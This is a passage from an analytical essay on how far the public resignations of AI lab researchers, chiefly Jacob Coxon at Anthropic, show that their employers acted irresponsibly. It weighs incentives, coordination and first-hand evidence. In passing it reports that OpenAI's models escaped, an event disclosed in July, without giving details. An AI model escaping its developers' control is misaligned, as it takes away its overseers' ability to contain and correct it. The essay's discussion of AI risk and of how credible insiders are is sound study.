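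Suppose half of a company's 100 researchers have such ties. If four of those 50 exit publicly, compared with one of the other 50, ties make a public exit four times as likely. But the other 46 researchers with ties have stayed, so ties alone do not explain why the four left.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, eleven months before Coxon resigned.

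If Sacks is right, an Anthropic employee who predicts disaster may only be repeating the company's message. Coxon anticipated this suspicion, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" in a post reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). His denial proves little, but he also accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and held no Anthropic shares when he left. Neither would make sense if he were trying to promote the company.

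By September 2026 other officials were attacking effective altruism directly. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the ideology "dangerous". Forlini describes such attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit broader anxiety about AI, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

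### Signs of a planned campaign

Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026), published on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, makes the fullest argument that activists planned the episode. It argues that effective altruists made a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, and that a network of connected organisations exploited the escape of OpenAI's models, the July letter from AI company employees and Coxon's resignation.

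Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Wang reports that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an Effective Altruism Forum account since 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, a funder that received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Another Guidelight leader, Steven Adler, worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. Wang calls its founder, Jason Crawford, an effective altruist, but Crawford is better known for promoting technological progress.

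Coxon's announcement also involved some planning. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before his posts, and three AI policy accounts shared the posts within 15 minutes. Paddo attributes the timing to an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper agrees to hold a story until a set time. Pirate Wires later reported that a public relations firm was booking his interviews.

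Coordination can mislead people by making one opinion look like many. Someone who sees ten organisations praise a resignation may count ten independent judgements, even if all ten share the same donors and their staff discussed it beforehand. But correcting for this does not weaken Coxon's own statement, because publicists and friendly accounts increase the number of people who hear an accusation without changing whether it is true.

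A map of who knows whom also does not show that anyone planned these events. Activists could hardly have scheduled the escape of OpenAI's models, which the companies disclosed on 21 July. The letter appeared a week later, which looks more like a quick reaction by people who already knew each other. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, as Lichtenberg notes, so the supposed campaign had support from senior people at the companies it was meant to slow down.

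One lab executive has raised a similar suspicion, but about non-profits rather than resignations. In October 2025 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company's subpoenas to Encode and other groups. He said OpenAI found it suspicious that several organisations had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. The groups may have been working together or may simply have had similar objections.

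People who oppose regulation organise too. Innovation Council Action, a political group with Sacks's blessing, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Carlsmith disclosed in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he showed his announcement to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it. If arranging publicity in advance made Coxon's reasons for leaving less credible, the same would apply to Carlsmith's reasons for joining.

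### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Rewards for leaving cannot explain why people who stayed at Anthropic endorsed parts of Coxon's warning. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, also responded, in a personal capacity. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In his view, nobody can yet reliably align such systems, and existing techniques only "nudge" them in the right direction.

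Neither man could expect to become known as a former insider or start a career as an independent critic by saying this. They also risked worrying potential investors, since Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public. They may still have gained some respect in the AI safety community, where Hubinger had worked before he joined Anthropic.

Sacks could reply that frightening statements make an AI company's products seem more powerful and so raise its value. That might explain why Hubinger would exaggerate, but Coxon would need a separate motive, such as a desire for fame as a former insider. If an outsider thinks each man has a 30% chance of having exaggerated for his own reason, and the two possibilities are independent, there is only a 9% chance that both did.

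The views of people who work together are probably not fully independent, because colleagues influence each other. Lambert thinks people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, have a "religious energy" that distorts their view of AI progress. If so, agreement among people at Anthropic shows what they believe but is weaker evidence that they are right.

But similar concerns exist outside the company. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. The figure was 10% on a question specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

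According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also told CNN on 13 September that he mostly agreed with Coxon. In a CBS News interview published the same day, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said, "We need to slow down," which is consistent with the reported remark but does not confirm it.

Amodei and Coxon still differed about the solution. Forlini complained that Coxon did not explain what people should do, but paddo notes that Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities in his sixth post. Amodei wrote in his 12 September essay that pacing AI development did not mean halting training.

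These endorsements support Coxon's claim that well-informed people inside the companies fear a catastrophe, but not an accusation that Anthropic broke its own rules or hid a failure. Hubinger thinks the company is trying its best, and The Next Web points out that Coxon never called its safety work fake. Employees of several rival companies also signed the July letter. If staff at a well-run company are as likely to express this fear as staff at a reckless one, the fear is not evidence that a company is reckless.

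### Incentives to stay

Anyone who asks what Coxon gained by leaving should also ask what his colleagues gain by staying. Many hold valuable stock, which gives them a financial incentive to believe that their employer does more good than harm. They may be right that someone less responsible would replace them if they left, but their pay also gives them a motive to believe it.

Outsiders should therefore discount the convenient parts of an employee's statement more than the awkward parts. It was awkward for someone at a company preparing to sell shares to admit that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's opinion that Anthropic is trying its best was more convenient, so it deserves less weight, though it may be true. Amodei, whose stake in Anthropic is worth billions of dollars, has an even stronger financial reason to prefer a slowdown that lets the company keep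 training models.

Some Anthropic employees may defend the company for charitable reasons. They have said they will give away billions of dollars, and someone who expects to pay for safety research with their shares may want Anthropic to succeed for the sake of that research. This motive could make their defence sincere but not more reliable.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing named the end of humanity among its risk factors, according to a headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page. Companies list even remote dangers in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors. The warning is therefore weak evidence that the directors expect a disaster, but after publishing it, the company would find it hard to dismiss the same concern from a former employee.

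### Tests for judging a public exit

A reader can start by asking what the person lost and what they expected to gain when they decided to leave. Rewards they could not have foreseen should not count against them. A large expected loss raises the likelihood ratio because the person is less likely to have been pretending to be concerned.

It also matters whether the reward depended on the criticism. Most research jobs don't depend on it, but a career as a commentator may, so the prospect of such a career makes the criticism a weaker signal.

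The accusation should also be specific and first-hand. A participant's account of a particular decision raises the ratio for misconduct more than a general forecast does, because such an account would be hard to produce at a company where nothing of the kind had happened, and colleagues could contradict it.

The table applies these tests to the three clearest cases and shows how each answer affects the likelihood ratio for the claim that the company acted irresponsibly. The baseline is a public exit about which an outsider knows nothing else.

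| Person | Loss expected at the time | Rewards that depended on criticism | Specific, first-hand claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Raises it strongly | Little effect | Raises it for OpenAI's exit agreements; lowers it for his forecast |
| Leike | Raises it slightly | Little effect | Raises it strongly |
| Coxon | Raises it | Lowers it slightly | Lowers it |

Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. As of April 2024, the community had rewarded few public critics with funding, so he could not count on the support he later received. But he had worked in the AI safety community before joining OpenAI, so his distrust may partly reflect older beliefs. His main claim was also a forecast about how the company would behave.

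The exit agreements were different, because Kokotajlo had received one himself and reporters could confirm the terms. His exit is strong evidence that he was sincere, but the agreements are better evidence of OpenAI's conduct.

Leike gave up less future pay, because Anthropic hired him the same month. However, he criticised OpenAI on 17 May 2024, before it withdrew its threat to cancel critics' vested shares, so he may have risked losing some of his own. Anthropic also hired Schulman, who had defended OpenAI, so Leike's new job probably did not depend on his criticism.

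Leike also had the most relevant first-hand knowledge. He had led the superalignment team and described disputes he took part in, including the team's struggle to get enough computing power. That complaint alone might mean little, since almost any research leader would like more, but in July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team's work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported later in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the company broke this promise. Of the three exits, his is the strongest evidence of irresponsible conduct.

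Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares were due, although he could have waited for them and still given the same warning, and this raises the ratio. His earlier beliefs lower it slightly, as does his interest in a career in independent commentary, which would depend on his public criticism.

He also had limited evidence about Anthropic. Accounts of how long he worked there range from six weeks to four months, as Goertzel notes, and he predicted that the company would compromise safety but did not claim to have seen it do so. He knew OpenAI much better, but his view that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", quoted by Nolan, is an impression of their attitudes rather than an account of a particular decision.

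Coxon's exit is much stronger evidence that people building AI privately fear it, because he was reporting what he had heard and colleagues publicly expressed the same fear. Outsiders can judge Anthropic's conduct from its published commitments, whatever they think of Coxon's motives. The Next Web reports that in February 2026, before Coxon joined, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable.
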